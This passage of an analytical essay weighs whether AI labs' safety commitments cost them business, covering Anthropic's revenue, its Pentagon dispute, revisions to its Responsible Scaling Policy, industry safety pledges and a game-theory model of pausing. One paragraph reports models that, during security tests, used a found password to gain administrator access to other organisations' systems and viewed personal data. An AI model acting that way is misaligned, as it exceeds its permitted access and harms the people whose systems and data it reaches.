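Anthropic achieved this growth with a smaller operating loss than OpenAI, losing $567 million in the third quarter while OpenAI lost $10.9 billion. Anthropic blames its loss mainly on expensive computing power that it bought under short-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, and neither cost comes from its safety commitments.

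### Users, and companies that are harder to compare

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Both audiences grew by roughly half, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same safety grade, so comparing them doesn't help show whether consumers prefer safer labs.

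User numbers are also a poor guide to revenue. About one in 12 of OpenAI's weekly users pays, or a little over 100 million. Anthropic depends more on business customers, and a company whose programmers use Claude all day can spend far more than a person who pays for a chatbot.

The companies with lower grades are harder to compare. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a popular AI product may never appear as separate sales. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had created accounts for its AI agent, Muse, in a month and a half. xAI is part of SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

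DeepSeek and Mistral release the weights of many of their models, so businesses can run those models without paying the developer. These companies' revenue therefore understates how widely customers use their models. A cautious lab could lose a lot of business to free models without any rival reporting higher sales.

### The contract Anthropic refused

The early-2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a more direct test, because a customer objected to specific safety terms on a known date. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

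Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from a court opinion. In January, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In September, it said it had stopped using them.

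A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else. The government also told military contractors that they couldn't do unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude but couldn't punish the company more widely for refusing its terms. A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

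Anthropic's direct loss was a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Its revenue grew 144% to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion, or $53 million a day. The entire contract was therefore worth less than four days of first-quarter sales.

Losing other customers could have hurt Anthropic much more. Contractors had a strong reason to drop Claude, and cautious companies might have avoided a supplier that the government called a security risk. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the April–June quarter, the first full one after the declaration. Even if many contractors left, new business more than made up for the lost revenue.

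Hours after the government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the Pentagon with models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic therefore lost a customer by refusing, and may not have prevented the uses it objected to.

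Consumers seem to have liked the refusal. Within days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart. The chart ranks apps against one another and doesn't show how many people paid. If 3% of new users had each paid $20 a month for a year, Anthropic would have needed about 28 million extra downloads to replace a $200 million contract.

The dispute may not explain the whole rise either. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT the same month, which angered many users, and Anthropic mocked the decision in Super Bowl commercials. Some people who switched to Claude may have cared more about adverts than about weapons.

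The Pentagon is also an unusual customer, because few buyers want AI for autonomous weapons and almost none can order other companies to stop dealing with a supplier. A lab that refused a common request from ordinary businesses could lose far more revenue, even if nobody retaliated.

### A quarter without its best model

Anthropic withheld its strongest model from most customers until 9 June 2026, near the end of the second quarter. Its revenue still rose by about $6.8 billion from the previous quarter.

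Most of that money must have come from older models. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and they were still unavailable when the essay was published later that month. If that is right, Anthropic's best model, which went on general sale on 9 June, was available for only about three days of the quarter. The last part of the wait was then due to a government order rather than a voluntary commitment.

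The growth shows that a lab can hold back its best model and still sell a great deal, though sales might have grown even faster if Anthropic had released it. Anthropic may have lost few sales if it was short of computing power, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company admits it has underestimated its computing needs.

The following quarter shows the risk of reading too much into these figures. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, even though it was selling a better model, Fable, for at least part of that time. Other changes had a bigger effect on sales than the better model did.

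One reason Anthropic's growth slowed was competition from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents that automate customers' work. Anthropic's own price cuts and contract discounts also reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and assuming customers had bought just as much, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown.

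Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models in everyday use compared with rival models. That explanation fits the timing better than a change in attitudes to safety does, because OpenAI's sales picked up when it released stronger models.

### The share price after the delay

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, but they had been moving a lot anyway.

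A 7% gain is small compared with the swings in Anthropic's share price after its initial public offering on 19 November at $83 a share. The shares closed that day 17% higher, at about $97, according to Associated Press. Fortune reported that they fell below $83 within a week, more than 14% below the first day's close, and that by 4 December they were at about $120, about 45% above the offer price.

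The recovery makes it unlikely that investors thought the delay would be disastrous. They may have expected it to cost very little or thought that other news mattered more. Anthropic hasn't yet released sales figures for the period after the announcement, so share prices can't be checked against what customers did.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic says that both strict safety commitments and a serious accident could drive customers away.

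The Pentagon dispute is its clearest example of the first danger. Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, as Nolan reports. It says customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. The filing isn't evidence that many customers have done so.

The second danger has already caused some incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Businesses that give AI agents access to their computers have reason to worry about this.

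Anthropic says that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that these models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It may lose customers to labs with better models if it slows down, but continuing at the same pace risks an accident that could also drive customers away.

These warnings need careful reading because companies list unlikely risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list runs to almost 70,000 words, while the list in Meta's filing had fewer than 16,000. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic wanted to look like a normal business, so it played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. By his reading, it told investors that the whole industry would have to slow frontier development together. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced the training delay on its own.

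Anthropic's ownership structure may help it keep commitments that investors dislike. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of the board. The founders also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

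An outside investor would therefore find it harder to force a change of course at Anthropic than at BP, which dropped its production pledge under investor pressure. But the founders could still weaken a commitment themselves. Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a sound way to govern a company but doesn't think it was built to enforce AI safety.

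### Do business buyers choose on safety?

Business customers can leave an AI lab quickly. Anthropic warns that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing while its customers can cut their usage at short notice. If many customers objected to its safety measures, the effect should appear in its revenue within months. By contrast, a carmaker that depends on one supplier's brakes may need years to switch suppliers.

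The available survey evidence suggests that buyers think first about practical results. *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, by the research and consulting firm Futurum Group, describes a survey from the first half of 2026 of 820 people who make decisions about AI at their organisations. The leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Futurum also says that buyers are paying more attention to reliability and security.

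These answers concern how buyers judge an AI project, not how they choose between labs. A buyer may judge a project by the money it saves but refuse to consider any supplier that fails a security review. Safety would then determine which labs could compete for the contract, even if it wasn't among the buyer's top measures of success. But the review would probably check for data leaks rather than catastrophic misuse, which matters less to the buyer.

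Even a survey with direct questions about catastrophic risks would probably exaggerate demand for safety, as surveys about Fair Trade coffee exaggerated demand for that. Managers can tell an interviewer that safety comes first without having to justify a higher bill to the finance department.

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its product releases or limit how it makes money from its best models. A reputation for safety may attract cautious customers while the safeguards behind it drive others away, and total revenue shows only the combined effect.

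### Other explanations for Anthropic's growth

With so few labs, the safest one could easily be the fastest-growing by chance. If safety had no effect on growth, the highest-rated lab would still grow fastest half the time in a comparison of two labs and a third of the time in a comparison of three. Even with comparable sales figures for all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, the highest-rated would grow fastest one time in nine.

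The grades are also a rough measure. A C+ is only slightly better than a C, so the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades is small compared with the difference in their growth. Reviewers relied largely on what companies publish, and four companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey. A rich company can afford more staff to write policies and answer questions, so commercial success may improve a company's grade without making its models safer.

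Better products are the most obvious alternative explanation. Landymore says Anthropic won over corporate customers with its coding tools while OpenAI concentrated on consumers. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also attributes OpenAI's rebound to demand for newer models and business products.

The timing supports this explanation. Anthropic was already known as the most safety-focused major lab in 2025, when its share of the two companies' combined revenue was only 27%. A reputation that changed little can't by itself explain why that share more than doubled within a year. The reputation could have become more valuable as businesses started to give AI agents more important work, but OpenAI's recovery suggests that many buyers still choose models on quality and price.

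Safety commitments can affect product quality, though. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If those people built better coding tools, the company's commitments helped it win customers who knew nothing about those commitments. A researcher who compared only labs with equally good models would miss this benefit.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a successful lab can afford more safety. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it in October, according to Mowshowitz. A lab with that much money can survive a six-week delay that might ruin a small competitor. This fits Shleifer's argument that owners with more profit can maintain a costly standard longer. But success evidently doesn't guarantee stricter promises. In February 2026, when its revenue was growing rapidly, Anthropic narrowed the conditions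 under which it would delay a dangerous model.

Fast growth can also hide a large loss of sales. If Anthropic's commitments had reduced its third-quarter revenue from $20 billion to the $17 billion it reported, it would have lost 15% of its sales and still have grown twelvefold in a year. Finding such a loss would require comparing Anthropic with a similar lab that made weaker commitments, and OpenAI differs from it in too many other ways.

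Finally, the sales record covers only the promises that labs have had to act on. Filters, restricted releases and a refused contract all have costs, but a promise to stop developing or selling a dangerous model could prevent most of a lab's growth. Suppose a lab makes a promise that would halve its sales if certain dangers appeared, and there is a 10% chance of that each year. After three years, there is a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that the promise has not reduced its sales. In that case, its revenue would look the same as that of a lab that never intended to keep the promise.

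## Have AI labs kept their voluntary safety commitments?

AI labs have mostly kept their promises to test models and publish safety policies, although several companies were late and some never published anything. They have a worse record on promises to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, before ever having to act on it.

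| Date | Who promised | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | 16 companies, to the White House | Test models, protect their weights, report on their risks and take other safety measures | By the end of 2024, companies had shown publicly that they did 53% of this on average |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind a model's dangers | Stronger safeguards in May 2025; promise dropped in February 2026 |
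| May 2024 | 16 companies, at a summit in Seoul | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Ten had done so by December 2025 |
| May 2024 | The same 16 companies | Not develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't control | Six published conditions for stopping both; four of those six weakened theirs |

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each company made eight commitments. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harm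 to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets only the staff who need its model weights access them. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had met.

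The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%, so the other ten companies averaged less than 50%.

Companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17%. Wang and colleagues used three indicators to score 16 companies on this promise, and 11 companies earned no points.

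A company may have kept its promise and still scored zero because it published nothing about it. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. The companies that signed in July 2023 also limited their promises to models more powerful than any then on the market, and some of them may never have built one.

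High scores also need caution, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising the White House anything. The study has no scores from before the commitments and none for companies that didn't sign, so it can't separate the effect of the promises from a selection effect. It does show that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, a year or more after most of them signed.

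### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that were easier to check. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

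Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks well before the deadline of 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly met every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. Meta had published a framework in time, but the group judged that it didn't cover everything Meta had promised. xAI had published only a draft, and its finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline.

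By December 2025, ten of the 16 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also recorded which frameworks contained conditions for halting the development or the deployment of a model. Its findings for the original signatories were:

| Framework in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
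| Conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Neither | Cohere |
| No framework | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Therefore, only six of the 16 companies had included both parts of the Seoul promise to stop in their own policies. METR recorded whether a framework contained conditions for stopping, but not how strict they were. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026, two years after they signed.

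A company can also publish a framework and then fall short in practice. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company has some freedom to decide when its promises apply.

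xAI had less of an excuse in July 2025, when it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but the absence of a report was easy for anyone to confirm.

OpenAI has also disclosed that outside testers finished examining a model only after many of its own employees had started using it. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment but lets them decide when outside testing is appropriate, so this isn't a clear breach. No other lab in the Future of Life Institute's review disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use, so OpenAI's practice may be better or worse than its rivals'.

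### Which promises the AI Safety Index says were weakened

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth, appeared in July 2026 and covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts set the grades, using 37 indicators. They concluded that the four highest-rated companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold:

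- **Anthropic** replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, under conditions that depend on its competitors.
- **OpenAI** gave itself room to adjust its safety requirements in response to what competitors do.
- **Google DeepMind** effectively cancelled the promises to pause in earlier versions of its framework.
- **Meta** also retreated. The framework that METR reviewed in December 2025 committed Meta to stop developing a model with critical risks that it couldn't reduce.

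These four companies also once banned military uses of their AI but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept the two limits that led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

The index has a slant. Axios notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risks. Mistral objects that the grades penalise companies that release their models' weights, because customers can add their own safety controls. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework.

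The grades also don't measure whether a company has kept its promises. A lab can drop a strong promise and still have a more detailed policy than its rivals. The panel gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the best grade in that category, while urging it to restore the promise it had dropped.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause worked

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and was the first company with a framework of this kind. Under the policy, Anthropic would test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a set level of danger, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development and deployment until they were.

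Anthropic described the requirements for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined. It expected to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. It also hoped that by then governments would help with protections no company could build alone.

Three smaller revisions followed. Version 2.0, in October 2024, broadened an emergency exception to also cover rivals with weaker safeguards. Version 2.1, in March 2025, refined the danger thresholds. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights.

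Later that month, Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards in place for the first time. It did so as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that its new model had reached the threshold. The safeguards included the costly first generation of its misuse filter. Anthropic therefore kept an expensive promise, although it had made the security requirements easier to meet just beforehand.

### What version 3.0 changed

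On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare it with the earlier versions. Both researchers write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The main changes were:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic pauses | No promise to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Same protections, whatever rivals do |
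| Security against thieves backed by a government | Required for more dangerous future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No such requirement; the industry should make a similar case at a higher level of ability |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular reports | One every three to six months |

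Anthropic also kept an officer to oversee compliance and an anonymous channel for staff to report violations. It added a public list of nonbinding safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and promised to publish its progress. One goal is to start unusually ambitious research projects on security.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that it could not solve the problem alone. It said that if one careful lab stops while others continue, the world faces much the same danger, and the careful lab loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but by 2026 the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth over safety rules. Some of the protections Anthropic had once envisaged may also be impossible for a single company, and it cites a report by RAND, a research organisation,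 which found that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high either. Laboratory trials gave unclear results and took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

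Williams and Freund say the old policy could even discourage honesty. A lab that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it, because the lab has more to lose by admitting the danger than one that can continue.

### Was the promise ever binding?

Critics accused Anthropic of letting people believe the pause was binding when it wasn't. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They write that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it, and that the emergency exception had made all its commitments conditional in principle. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes what Anthropic gave up as "implied unilateral commitments". Other critics reply that the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

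The first version of the policy supports those critics. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe, so ordinary competition from OpenAI or Google would not have qualified. Someone who read the policy that year and decided to work for Anthropic, or to defend it in public, had good reason to think the company would pause even if its rivals didn't. Anyone who still believed this after October 2024 had to overlook an exception that Anthropic had published.

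Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about its limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed.

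They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it needs an outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. They also say it could have promised a minimum level of spending or staffing for its safety goals, regardless of what its rivals did. If the problem really is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should also have campaigned harder for regulation.

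Williams and Freund's assessment depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause under its old policy. If Anthropic would never have paused, dropping the promise did the public little harm and removed a misleading assurance. But even a small chance, say 10%, that it would have paused when a model proved too dangerous could have been valuable. A public pause by a leading lab would have been a credible warning to governments, as Williams and Freund acknowledge, because the lab would have sacrificed a lot to give it. A report that describes a high risk and then explains why the company is going ahead is a much weaker warning.

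Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, says in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates the change at Anthropic, which still promises some safeguards unconditionally. Version 3.0 also still allows the company to pause if it chooses to.

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. One of the index's reviewers argues that the decision undermined safety frameworks across the industry. It can't explain OpenAI's retreat, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors ten months earlier, in April 2025. Meta's retreat fits the timing better, since its promise to stop development was still in place in December 2025. But the timing doesn't show that Meta was following Anthropic, because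 both companies may have faced the same pressures.

### Does cost explain which promises survived?

Much of the record is consistent with labs dropping the safety promises that burden them most. Labs have generally continued to test models and publish reports on them. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which it says it introduced at "reasonable costs", but dropped its promises of a pause and of much stronger security. At the pace of progress described earlier, a six-month pause would set a lab back about 7 points on Epoch AI's index, more than Claude Fable 5.2's 5-point lead at release.

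The bans on military use also fit this pattern. A company with such a ban gives up all sales to a large customer, and four companies dropped their bans as governments became more interested in buying AI.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic dropped the promise because it was vague. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail and kept it, but had barely defined ASL-4, which disappeared from the policy. A vague promise is hard to plan for, and nobody can prove that a company has broken it. But a vague promise is also easy to keep on paper. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy, but chose not to because this would have defeated their purpose. Vagueness therefore does more to explain why outsiders couldn't enforce the promise than why Anthropic dropped it.

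Companies also failed to keep some clear promises. Six companies still had not published a framework ten months after the deadline in the Seoul commitment. Anthropic dropped its threshold for AI that could replace an entry-level researcher, although that threshold was more specific than most.

Labs might also have relaxed their promises because they came to think AI was less dangerous, which may explain a few details. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of dangers without giving a reason, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think these weapons are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic hasn't come to see AI as less dangerous overall. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, and his warnings became sharper as the company weakened its promises.

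Anthropic did come to believe that governments wouldn't act soon and that a pause by one lab would achieve little. These beliefs are hard to separate from cost, because a pause is expensive mainly when rivals keep going. Anthropic's filter against biological weapons also does limited good if rivals don't have one, because someone who is refused can try another supplier, as with DNA screening. If doubts about rivals fully explained the change to the pause commitment, Anthropic should have made the filter conditional as well. Instead, it kept the filter unconditionally and dropped the pause, and an obvious difference between them is that the filter costs far less.

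Neither Samsung nor IBM had published a safety framework by December 2025, though writing one is cheap for companies that large, so cost doesn't explain every missed commitment. They had little to gain from publishing one and faced no penalty for not doing so. Few people seem to have noticed, as with the corporate climate targets that disappeared before 2020.

Anthropic has also accepted large costs since it dropped the pause. Two days after publishing version 3.0, it refused the Pentagon's terms, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model, although no rule required it to. The pause commitment would have obliged it to stop for as long as its safeguards weren't ready, which could have lasted years. The company seems willing to accept a cost it can estimate and limit, but not to commit in advance to one with no upper bound.

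This explanation fits the record best, but the evidence comes from a few companies, and the most expensive promises were usually the vaguest. Anthropic's written policy has also been a poor guide to some of its decisions. Earlier versions listed cyberattacks only as a danger to keep assessing, and version 3.0 removed that reference. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from most customers because it was so good at hacking.

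## Do commitments last longer when they depend on rivals or on law?

California and the European Union now require AI labs to maintain some safety practices, but mostly cheap ones, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting accidents. Promises that depend on what rivals do are easier to keep than unconditional ones, partly because they often require nothing. Anthropic rebuilt its policy around such promises only in February 2026, so it is too early to know how long they will last. The heads of the leading labs have also proposed joint limits on AI progress, which antitrust law could obstruct.

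### Anthropic's promises about its rivals

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that applies only if rivals act in a stated way. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains three:

| Promise | What Anthropic must know about rivals | What it will then do |
|---|---|---|
| Use a clear lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
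| Match careful rivals | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| Copy a better safeguard | One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress roughly doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and admits it is hard to define.

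To know it has a clear lead, Anthropic needs information about models its rivals haven't released and may not have announced. The promise also limits how long Anthropic would have to pause. If it were three months ahead, it could resume work after about three months even if its safeguards weren't ready, because its lead would be gone.

The promise to match careful rivals requires even more information, because it depends on all of them. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models and Anthropic is 90% sure that each one is safe. If those judgements are independent, the chance that all five are safe is only 59% (0.9⁵), which falls short of the "strong evidence" the policy requires.

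Copying a safeguard requires the least knowledge because Anthropic only needs to learn about one rival's safeguard, which the rival may have published, and estimate its cost. The promise to copy safeguards also covers models that are not highly capable.

### What happens in a close race

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are each a few weeks from having a highly capable model. Anthropic has no clear lead, so its promise to delay when it has one doesn't apply. If OpenAI and every other lab at that level have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them, even if that means a delay. If even one of those labs lacks them, Anthropic doesn't have to delay under either promise and only has to try to copy better safeguards that it can afford.

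A near tie is realistic, since the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November 2026. A lab also has the most to gain from cutting corners on safety when it is nearly tied with a rival.

Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that its promises don't cover. It has also made it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and its trust must both approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe its own efforts to encourage regulation.

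### Escape clauses work the other way round

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy was strict by default. Its emergency exception, broadened in 2024, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also promised to press the US government to act if this happened.

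OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

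The two designs have opposite effects when a lab doesn't know what its rivals are doing. An escape clause makes the lab keep its strict rules until it has evidence that a rival is careless, whereas under Anthropic's current policy the lab must delay only if it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. Labs know little about each other's unreleased models, so replacing an escape clause with the current policy weakens the promise even if no rival changes its behaviour.

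Outsiders can also check OpenAI's clause more easily than Anthropic's old one, because a release is a public event. Under Anthropic's old wording, whether a rival was "about to" pass a threshold was a guess, and a lab that wants to relax its rules has a reason to guess that a rival is.

### A two-lab example

Suppose labs A and B each earn 10 a quarter while both race to build better models. Delaying costs a lab 1 in late sales. If only one delays, it also loses 4 in business to the other. If both delay, each gains 3 because a disaster that would hurt both becomes less likely.

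| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A earns 12, B earns 12 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| **A races** | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If A promises to delay no matter what B does, B can race and leave A with a payoff of 5. If A instead promises to delay only while B does, and can see what B is doing, the condition protects A from being undercut, and A earns either 12 or 10.

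However, if B makes the same promise, each lab may wait for the other to stop first. Both then keep racing and earn 10 without breaking their promises. They could avoid this by agreeing on a date, for example by promising to stop on 1 March if an auditor has received both signatures by then. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals has no such date. If every lab adopted it and none had strong safeguards, the promise wouldn't require any lab to build them.

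The promise also fails if A can't check on B. Suppose A believes B will really delay with probability *p*. If A delays, it expects to earn 12*p* + 5(1 − *p*), compared with 10 if both race. Delaying is better than an open race only if *p* is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

Whether B gains from cheating also depends on how quickly A detects it. If B keeps its promise for a year, it earns 4 × 12 = 48. If B cheats and A responds after one quarter, B earns 14 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 44. If A takes three quarters to notice, B earns 14 + 14 + 14 + 10 = 52. In this example, cheating is more profitable over a year only if it stays hidden for more than six months.

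### Can labs check on one another?

Labs want to hide much of the information their rivals would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

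An evaluator that all sides trust could confirm that a lab was keeping its promise without revealing the lab's secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic now gives them. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But evaluators at Anthropic can't show what OpenAI or a Chinese developer is doing, so the promise to match careful rivals would require evaluators at every relevant lab.

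In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) objects to the comparison with banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and that METR has no such power. Outside evaluators could still deter cheating if rival labs would respond to the evaluators' reports, as in the two-lab example, but they would do little if every lab preferred to race.

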